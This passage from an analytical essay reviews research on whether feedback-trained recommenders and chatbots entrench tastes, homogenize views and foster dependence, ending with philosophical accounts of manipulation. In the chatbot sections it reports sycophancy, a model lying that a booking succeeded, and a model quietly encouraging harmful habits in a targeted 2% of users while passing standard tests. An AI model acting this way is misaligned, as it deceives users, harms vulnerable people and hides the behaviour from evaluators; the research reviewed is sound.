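where $r_{tj}$ is the number of stars she gave book $j$ and $m_{tj}^i$ is how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. Her recent scores determine her usual range, which in Rystrøm's version extends two standard deviations either side of their average. If her score goes above this range and later falls below it, she counts as having changed her taste. Her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores within the range in between:

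$$\text{BtE}^i = \sum_{t_X < \tau < t_Y} c_\tau^i,$$

where $t_X$ is when her score was above the range and $t_Y$ is when it fell below. If her thriller scores in between were 8, 6, 5 and 4, her barrier is 23. If they were only 8 and 6, it is 14.

Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, after allowing for how many books people rated during each change. Over 20 years, this comes to about 43%. There are several problems with treating this as evidence that Amazon made its customers' tastes harder to change.

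The formula doesn't include what Amazon recommended. The barrier would also rise if readers began to lose interest in thrillers more gradually for reasons unrelated to Amazon, or if reviewers became more generous, since it is a sum of star ratings. As Rystrøm points out, Amazon's recommender probably learned mainly from what people browsed and bought, so it could have picked up a reader's new taste without any ratings from her.

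The sample is also unusual. The original data contained about 51 million ratings by 15 million people, but only about 50,000 of those people, roughly 0.3%, had rated enough books and changed their taste in the required way. Most customers don't write reviews at all. More importantly, a reader whose taste never changed has no Barrier-to-Exit, so this measure of entrenchment would have left out someone whom Amazon had kept reading thrillers for 20 years. Rystrøm concludes that the study doesn't provide a "smoking gun" for preference manipulation.

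Automated accounts can measure more directly how quickly a recommender responds. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in which automated accounts imitated the viewing histories of real YouTube users, then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extremist part of their history. According to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds*, the recommendations beside the video took about 30 videos to change, and those on the homepage took longer. But these accounts were programmed to switch, whereas a person has to want to watch something else first, and she may not want to while her recommendations are still full of the old videos.

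### Why there are no long studies of taste

A convincing study of entrenchment would measure what people like separately from what the feed gets them to play. It would follow them for years and compare them with similar people who had a different feed or none. None of the studies above does all of this, largely because the companies decide what researchers can see and change.

Lee and Hosanagar wanted to run their experiment longer, but this wasn't feasible at the company they worked with, and they couldn't choose which recommenders it tested. Rystrøm used public ratings because Amazon doesn't share its browsing and purchase data. Liu and colleagues had to build their own version of YouTube. Researchers employed by a platform can do much more, as those at Netflix did, but then the public has to rely on a company's account of its own product. Barlacchi and colleagues also list platform policies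 and short observation periods among the main limitations of field studies.

The companies already have some of what a better study would need. Netflix regularly keeps a small share of its members on an old recommender to measure its progress. At the time of the podcast experiment, Spotify excluded a group of users from tests on the home screen. A company could run such a comparison for several years and occasionally ask both groups to rate songs or films chosen by researchers, including kinds their feeds rarely offered. If people with the newer feed had become less open to unfamiliar music, their ratings might show it even if their listening history didn't.

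This would still only compare one recommender with another. To learn how recommenders themselves affect taste, a company would have to take them away from some users for years. That could be expensive, since the Netflix model predicts that random recommendations alone would reduce engagement by 16%. Some of those users would probably cancel, and the ones who stayed would no longer be a fair comparison with users who kept their recommender.

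## Do chatbots trained on approval entrench views and make people alike?

Most recommender experiments record what people play or buy. Researchers who study chatbots more often ask people what they think, though usually only once, right after a short conversation.

### How approval gets into a chatbot

The older way to train a chatbot on approval is to pay raters to compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that ratings from ordinary users are free and could allow continuous training.

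Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding. If the chatbot tells him he was, he feels better at once and may leave a thumbs-up. Advice to apologize might help him more, but he would only find that out weeks after rating it. A paid rater, who has no stake in the wedding, may prefer the blunter answer. A model usually gets no information about a paid rater, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. Users reveal a lot about themselves, so a model trained on their feedback can learn to please different kinds of user in different ways.

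Personal memory lets a chatbot carry details about a user from one conversation to the next, so it has more information to draw on when it answers her. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap" in their model of personal assistants, in which the better an assistant matches a user's values, the more she uses it. She may therefore keep relying on it even as both fail to keep up with a changing world.

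### The update OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs-up signal and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes.

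Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and gave more weight to the users' response. The kind of feedback that had probably contributed to the problem therefore also made it harder to notice. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems like this even when tests on users look good.

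### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues took a small, safety-trained chatbot from Meta and repeatedly trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. The simulated users liked agreement on political questions, and the chatbot, already fairly agreeable, learned to endorse even extreme views. They also disliked hearing that a booking tool had failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

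In a therapy setting, the researchers made some users approve when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour.

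The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so these results don't show how many real people reward a chatbot for encouraging them. But they suggest that a company could harm a small group of users without noticing it in its averages. The chatbot learned this behaviour in conversations of one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't make the behaviour much worse.

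### Does flattery make people surer they are right?

The main evidence on real users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 chatbot models endorsed what a user had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had judged to show the poster in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

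The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
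|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (1–7) | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures show how much higher or lower people scored with the flattering replies than with the critical ones. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already knew the other side of the story. An apology or an admission of fault appeared in 75% of the letters that participants in the critical condition wrote to the other person, compared with 50% in the flattering condition.

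Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality and said they would be more likely to return for similar advice. Training a chatbot on ratings like these would reward flattery. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers partly to this stated willingness to return, which is much weaker evidence of dependence than being unable to manage without the chatbot. In one experiment, participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but flattery had a similar effect on both groups' belief that they were right.

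All the experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and none included a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues left it out because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Without it, it's hard to tell which chatbot changed people's minds. Suppose a man would have rated himself 5 out of 7 without any advice. If flattery leaves him at 5 and criticism lowers him to 4, the difference is one point. The difference would also be one point if he started at 4 and flattery raised him to 5 while criticism had no effect. Flattery left his view unchallenged in the first case and intensified it in the second.

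The experiments also measured people's views right after the advice. We don't know whether people remained more certain a month later, or whether a friend would have found it harder to change their minds. Either would be better evidence of entrenchment.

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which has the same title, reported only the first and third experiments. The experiment they added for *Science* found the same pattern with new participants, though it came from the same team and used some of the same replies. The models they tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which companies have since replaced, so the 51% figure may not describe today's chatbots. The effect on people depends less on the model, since any chatbot that gave the same replies would presumably influence them in much the same way.

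### When everyone's chatbot learns from everyone

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that when many people use the same chatbot and it learns from all of them, the population will eventually settle on false beliefs that are hard to change with new evidence. People's views would then be both entrenched and more alike.

In their mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown number $\mu$. Each person keeps making noisy measurements of it and also hears what the AI believes. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the precision of person $i$'s own evidence at step $t$, meaning one divided by its variance, so that higher precision means more confidence. Her overall precision is then

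$$q_{i,t+1} = p_{i,t+1} + \lambda_2\, q_{\text{AI},t},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is how much people trust the AI. Her best guess is the average of her own estimate and the AI's, weighted by these two terms. The AI combines everyone's overall beliefs in the same way, multiplying each person's precision by $\lambda_1$, its trust in people.

People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, though it partly consists of what they told it. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a certain diet works. The chatbot becomes slightly more confident about the diet and recommends it to her. She takes this as a second opinion, becomes more confident, and passes that extra confidence back to the chatbot.

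Each round trip multiplies this recycled confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If the product is greater than 1, the recycled part grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount at each step. Errors in the earliest measurements therefore end up outweighing everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues state the result as

$$\Pr\left[\lim_{t\to\infty} \hat{\nu}_{i,t} = \mu\right] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1, \\ 0 & \text{if } (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1, \end{cases}$$

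where $\hat{\nu}_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s overall best guess. (The paper prints the symbol for her private estimate here, but that always converges to the truth, so it must mean the overall one.)

With 100 people, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. But this assumes that the AI adds up people's opinions as if each were independent evidence. If it gave each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the product would be $\lambda_2$, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. If a personal assistant learns from only one user, lock-in requires at least one of them to trust the other more than itself. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that the model leaves out forces such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions.

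They then tried a version in ordinary language. A language model played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up bunched near one extreme. In one case, they started evenly balanced and finished at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

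Some convergence is unsurprising, since the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The move to extremes is more interesting, because simple averaging would have left an evenly divided group in the middle. But it could be a quirk of how language models summarize and revise opinions.

### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted the concepts that appeared in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of the diversity of users' messages is equivalent to

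$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\mathcal{T}| \,/\, |\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}|\,\right]}{\log |\mathcal{T}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of concepts in the tree and $|\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}|$ is the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts, $u$ and $v$. If the tree has 10,000 concepts and two random ones always share a branch of 100, diversity is 0.5. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. The researchers focused on concepts to do with morality, politics or religion.

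The first hypothesis was that diversity would fall over time. On the main measure, it fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.

The second was that diversity would start falling faster whenever a new version, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. The researchers looked for a sudden bend in the trend on those dates, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, they found a downward bend at all three version changes for which they had data, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. They also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between individual users. In that analysis, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

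Qiu and colleagues say that the evidence from WildChat partially supports their hypothesis. They don't know why diversity dropped at the version changes, and other events around the same time could have affected the results. A fall in diversity is a much weaker finding than lock-in, which would require beliefs to be false and hard to change.

The results also measure only what people typed. If a new version wrote better history essays, more students might have used it to write theirs, and the messages would have become less varied without anyone changing their mind. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much each version learned from conversations like these, so the bends don't show that the full loop was operating.

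### Do different chatbots give everyone the same answers?

People could also become more alike because their chatbots give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

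In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

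Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style, even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs, like a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, typically have a similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all the pairs of answers in the original study, the figure was 61%, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So a real effect remains, but it is smaller than it first looked. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the one they quote, and describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference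 for scale.)

The newer models Schaeffer and colleagues tested, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, seem about as repetitive. Their answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805. A river appeared in 80.5% of their metaphors about time, though time was one of the least varied of 12 topics. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the obvious metaphor, made the most common idea appear less often but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

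Neither paper shows that the models are less varied than people. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a hundred poets might make the comparison almost as often as a hundred chatbots. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, so they didn't use the data. If they were right, participants were submitting models' answers instead of their own, which is one way similar answers can spread.

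### From similar answers to similar people

Two people who get the same metaphor from a chatbot become more alike only if it affects what they write or think. They may also phrase their requests differently, reject the first suggestion or ask for something stranger, though Jiang and colleagues found that rewording a request could still produce some of the same phrases.

Studies of people using AI offer some evidence that it makes their work more alike. Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that generative AI increased individual creativity but made new content less diverse collectively. For example, twenty best men might each give a better wedding speech with a chatbot's help, but all compare marriage to a voyage. Their speeches would be more alike, but their tastes might not have changed.

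In a randomized experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), which Tomašev and colleagues describe, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy issues. If millions of people used a model with the same slant, their opinions could become more alike, as well as their writing. But because the researchers used an opinionated model, the experiment doesn't show how strongly ordinary chatbots lean, or whether they all lean the same way.

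### Is approval to blame, or shared data?

Training on approval probably contributes to sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattery highly, and in simulations by Williams and colleagues, training on approval made a chatbot more sycophantic. But Williams and colleagues also say it is unclear how much of the sycophancy in existing chatbots comes from this training and how much was already in the text they learned from. Feedback can also counteract sycophancy, as OpenAI's main reward signal apparently did before the April update.

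The case that chatbots trained on approval make people alike is weaker. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set and compared their ratings with the scores of reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. The reward models were less accurate when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. So if people like river and thief metaphors equally, but a reward model scores river metaphors slightly higher, training could make a chatbot use them nearly every time.

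This might explain why one chatbot repeats itself. For different companies' chatbots to become alike in this way, their reward models would have to score the same answers highly. The chatbots could also be alike because they learned from much of the same text, or because some trained on text from other chatbots. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. The WildChat analysis can't identify it either, because a new version of GPT may differ from the old one in both its basic training data and its feedback training.

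A company could test this by giving the same requests to a model before and after its feedback training. If the answers were already alike before that training, approval wouldn't be the main cause. To find out what approval from users adds, the company could train two copies of the model, one with thumbs-up ratings and one without, and give them to different groups of people. It could then compare what each group writes and thinks when the chatbot is switched off.

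## When does reliance become fostered dependence?

Heavy use isn't enough to make reliance a problem, and neither is being unable to manage without something. A short-sighted man may wear his glasses all day and be unable to drive without them, but that gives him no reason to wear them less. People rely on maps and doctors in much the same way.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She has lost a skill, but they don't consider her disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately, judge it by her own values and act on them. They are warier about doctors, who control patients' access to prescription drugs and shape what patients understand about their own health. A bad doctor could do a patient a lot of harm, which is partly why the medical profession requires ethical training.

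Four things would make a case of reliance more troubling:

- The person wants to use the system less and can't.
- She loses a skill or a relationship that matters to her.
- Leaving would be difficult or distressing.
- The company gains from her reliance, and its system promotes it.

None of these signs is enough by itself. The man with the glasses can't easily give them up, and his optician gains from short sight without causing it. Many people have forgotten how to do long division and don't miss it. The wish to cut down isn't essential, since a smoker who has never wanted to stop can still be dependent on cigarettes. But a woman who showed all four signs with a chatbot could reasonably complain.

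Dependence is fostered only if the company or its system does something to promote it. A chatbot could leave someone unable to write a letter even if its developer had tried hard to prevent this.

### Wanting to use it less

Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered. People have short-term wants, such as comfort or relief, alongside practical goals, longer-term commitments and values. They also tend to give too much weight to whatever is immediate. A woman may plan on Monday to spend half an hour on Instagram on Friday evening, then spend two hours. Both the plan and the two hours reflect something she wants, but training a feed on engagement rewards it only for the two hours.

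Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure how much of people's social media use is of this kind. In 2020 they ran an experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, covering Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One intervention gave people a temporary incentive to use social media less, and the other let them set limits on their own future screen time.

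People kept using social media less after the incentive ended, which suggests that social media are habit-forming. If using Instagram today had no effect on how much someone wanted to use it next month, she would have gone straight back to her old level. The limits also reduced use substantially, which suggests problems with self-control. Someone who already used Instagram exactly as much as she wanted to would have no reason to limit herself.

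Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on these apps, that would be about 37 minutes. The figure depends on the model, because nobody can observe how much people would use social media with perfect self-control. They also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. In a policy brief for Brookings (2026), they add that habits make the problem worse over time, because an extra half-hour tonight makes it a little harder to stop next week.

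This is good evidence that many people use social media more than they would like to. It isn't evidence that training on user feedback is the reason. The experiment changed people's incentives and limits, but it didn't change what their feeds showed them. Some of the use was in web browsers, which don't rank anything, and some people would probably check Facebook too often even if it listed their friends' posts in order of time. (According to Brookings, a March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, but a platform can be addictive by design without learning from anyone's clicks.)

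### A chatbot that people liked less and missed more

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but people dependent on drugs or gambling can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in people who talk to chatbots.

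They needed a chatbot whose friendliness they could adjust precisely. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a vector $v$ that makes Llama 3.1 70B more relationship-seeking, meaning that it jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had experiences and shows an interest in the user. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations $h$:

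$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

The chatbot is cold and formal at $\lambda = -1$, behaves as usual at $\lambda = 0$, and is very warm at $\lambda = 1$. The researchers compared its replies with those of 100 other models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the chatbot at $\lambda = 0.28$.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when their conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month. Their sadness also grew faster, mostly because of a rise in the final week, when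 they were about to lose daily access. The relationship-seeking versions increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health.

Attachment and appeal both peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot, and more warmth than that put people off. So a company that wanted to keep its users attached wouldn't need to make its chatbot express love for them.

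Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is strong evidence that a chatbot's design can make people more attached to it, but weaker evidence of dependence. People can be sad to lose something without depending on it, as when a good television series ends, and the participants talked to the chatbot every weekday because the study required it. The trial didn't test whether people who wanted to stop would have found it hard.

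Kirk and colleagues also measured what they called reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice. A relationship-seeking chatbot raised reliance by 2.7 points. Talking about emotional topics instead of UK policy raised it by 8.6 points, and this gap widened over the month. The topic had a larger effect than the chatbot's relationship-seeking, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because a debate about government policy offers little advice to act on. Useful advice would also raise the reliance score.

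### Less time with other people

A chatbot could also lead someone to lose a relationship, by taking up time she would have spent with friends or by making their company seem less necessary. Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026) examined this in a large trial of 12,365 French adults. Half were assigned to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual.

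Participants in the first group found their conversations pleasant but became lonelier than the control group, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. In an interview for Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), Fréget guessed that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. That would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattering replies made people less willing to repair a relationship.

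This trial is the best evidence here that chatbot conversations can displace human company, because it compared participants with people who carried on as usual. It doesn't show that the participants had become dependent, since the researchers had asked them to talk to a chatbot every day. People who would never have chosen to confide in a chatbot may also react differently from those who seek one out. Participants could pick any tool, so the trial can't show whether chatbots trained heavily on approval did more harm than others.

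In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it.

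None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. But regardless of condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. People who trusted it more or found it more socially attractive were also more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways.

The researchers didn't assign anyone to be a heavy user, so this doesn't show that heavy use harms people. A man whose wife has just left him may talk to a chatbot for three hours a day and feel terribly lonely, and the separation could explain both. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggests that the influence may run both ways. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so may have made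 them lonelier over time.

The French results don't contradict the lack of randomized effects in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so if all the versions had made people lonelier by the same amount, comparing them would have shown no difference.

Other studies have found that chatbots help with loneliness. Experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) support that claim, and Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. But in a trial of 296 first-semester students, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), texting a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks reduced loneliness, while an AI designed as an ideal supportive friend did no better than a one-sentence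 daily journal.

The different results may depend partly on what the chatbot replaces. An elderly woman who lives alone and rarely has visitors has little company to lose, so a chatbot's company may be an improvement even if she comes to rely on it.

### Handing over decisions

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that people were handing their judgement over to the chatbot. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude models rated the conversations. The findings are unflattering to the company, but outsiders can't check the ratings against the original conversations. The researchers published their prompts so that other companies could try the same analysis.

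They defined disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation would score highly if someone kept asking Claude whether she was a good person, or got it to write every message to her boyfriend.

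Separately, they rated reliance on a scale of four levels:

| Level | Signs of reliance in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI is one tool among many, and the user functions normally without it |
| Mild | The user checks it habitually or feels uncomfortable without it |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable |
| Severe | The user can't function without it |

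By these standards, the short-sighted man is at least moderately dependent on his glasses. Sharma and colleagues seem to recognize this difficulty, since they call reliance an amplifying factor, something that may make disempowerment more likely, rather than treating it as disempowering in itself. Conversations with more signs of reliance tended to have more potential for disempowerment. But the same Claude model rated both from the same transcript, so its general impression of a conversation may have influenced both ratings.

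Severe reliance on Claude is much more worrying than a man's reliance on his glasses. In one group of conversations, people consulted Claude on medical, legal and family matters and even on whether to shower or eat first. Some kept returning after saying they intended to act on their own, and some worried about running out of messages. Others dismissed therapy or their families as useless. About a quarter of the people in conversations with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have no working support from anyone else. These cases show several of the troubling signs at once, but the people may have lost their support before they used Claude.

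In other conversations, Claude wrote people's romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one. Some people regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, feeling that the words weren't really theirs. The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. They think the true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

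The potential for disempowerment was much more common than these confirmed cases and varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for it, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

These numbers are rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a rater who marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level in every case that wasn't severe. A language model also wrote the summaries describing particular groups, and the researchers noticed that these weren't always faithful to the conversations.

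The study also can't show that anyone lost a skill. The researchers saw single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asks Claude to write all his messages used to write good ones himself. They weren't trying to measure skill loss either. Suppose a woman short of time asks a chatbot to write her public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment misstates her view. She has been disempowered by their definition, although she could still have written an accurate comment herself.

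### Does approval reward dependence?

Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising have a reason to want people to keep coming back, but the responses that training rewards determine whether it promotes dependence. A chatbot trained on whether users return the next day, one of the signals Han and colleagues list, could earn more reward by encouraging people to consult it on every decision.

Sharma and colleagues studied what users reward in more than 500,000 conversations rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment: distorted beliefs, delegated value judgements and delegated actions.

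The share of thumbs-up was also above average in conversations where people seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. But it was well below average in conversations with signs that people had acted against their own values, probably because many of those signs were expressions of regret. People therefore seem to rate conversations lower when they notice the harm, and higher in some cases when they don't.

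This is evidence that training on thumbs-up ratings could reward a model when people hand over their judgement to it, but it doesn't show how those people would have rated a different answer to the same question. People with personal problems may give a thumbs-up more readily than people trying to fix code, though the researchers found similar patterns across subjects, which makes this less likely. The ratings also concern disempowerment, so they don't show whether people who rely heavily on Claude give it more approval.

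The potential for disempowerment became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. That was soon after the release of new Claude models, but the rise took several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. One possible cause is that chatbots now make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people may give ratings to complain about them. Personal conversations could then make up a larger share of rated conversations without becoming more common overall.

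The trial by Kirk and colleagues is another reason to worry about training on approval. People initially found relationship-seeking chatbots much more engaging, but not more helpful, and most of that advantage disappeared within a month. A company that trained on ratings of first conversations would give too much weight to friendliness and could end up with a chatbot that people become attached to without benefiting from it. But the researchers set the chatbots' friendliness themselves, so they didn't show that training on ratings would produce such a chatbot.

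Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing the training itself. They used a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that disempower the user, and collected 32 answers from Claude to each. They then picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from a small set of these, then from larger and larger sets. If the preference model had favored disempowering answers, such answers would have been picked more often as the sets grew.

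The rate hardly changed in either direction, so this preference model neither shared nor corrected the bias in users' raw ratings. The prompts were artificial, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversations, and it may not apply to other companies' preference models either. It also depends on what counts as disempowering. If someone asked Claude to make a moral judgement for her, a direct answer counted as disempowering, while refusing or asking what she valued did not. Many people would want a direct answer from a friend, and getting one wouldn't necessarily make them dependent on that friend.

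## Does it count as manipulation?

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives someone good reasons, and from coercion, which leaves someone no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about what manipulation is. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

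Most philosophers don't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, for example, may be doing the right thing. So whether a music feed manipulates its listeners is a separate question from whether it wrongs them, although manipulating them would count against the feed.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

If subliminal advertising worked as well as people imagine, a message too brief to notice could make someone buy a Coke. Nearly everyone would call this manipulation. The natural explanation is that the message bypassed the person's reasoning, whereas persuasion would have engaged it. But few manipulators can bypass reasoning like this, and someone who gives in to a guilt trip has often thought about it a great deal. Counting any influence that isn't rational as manipulation would be too broad, because it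 would include a frightening picture of what smoking does or a smart suit at a job interview.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that a manipulator can rely entirely on good reasons. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. He gives her sensible advice and sound arguments in the meantime to win her trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. If she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her for two months, even though all his advice was good.

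On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, excessive guilt or too much attention to something unimportant. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago leads Othello to believe falsely that his wife is unfaithful. The account explains what lies and guilt trips have in common, and it counts Iago as a manipulator even though Othello thinks about what Iago tells him. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone isn't tricking them, because they know what he wants and why he keeps asking.

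Nagging fits the pressure account better. In an example from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if her patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, so this isn't coercion, but she didn't persuade him either. On this account, manipulation falls between persuasion and coercion on a scale of pressure. But Iago can deceive Othello without pressuring him, so pressure can't explain all manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

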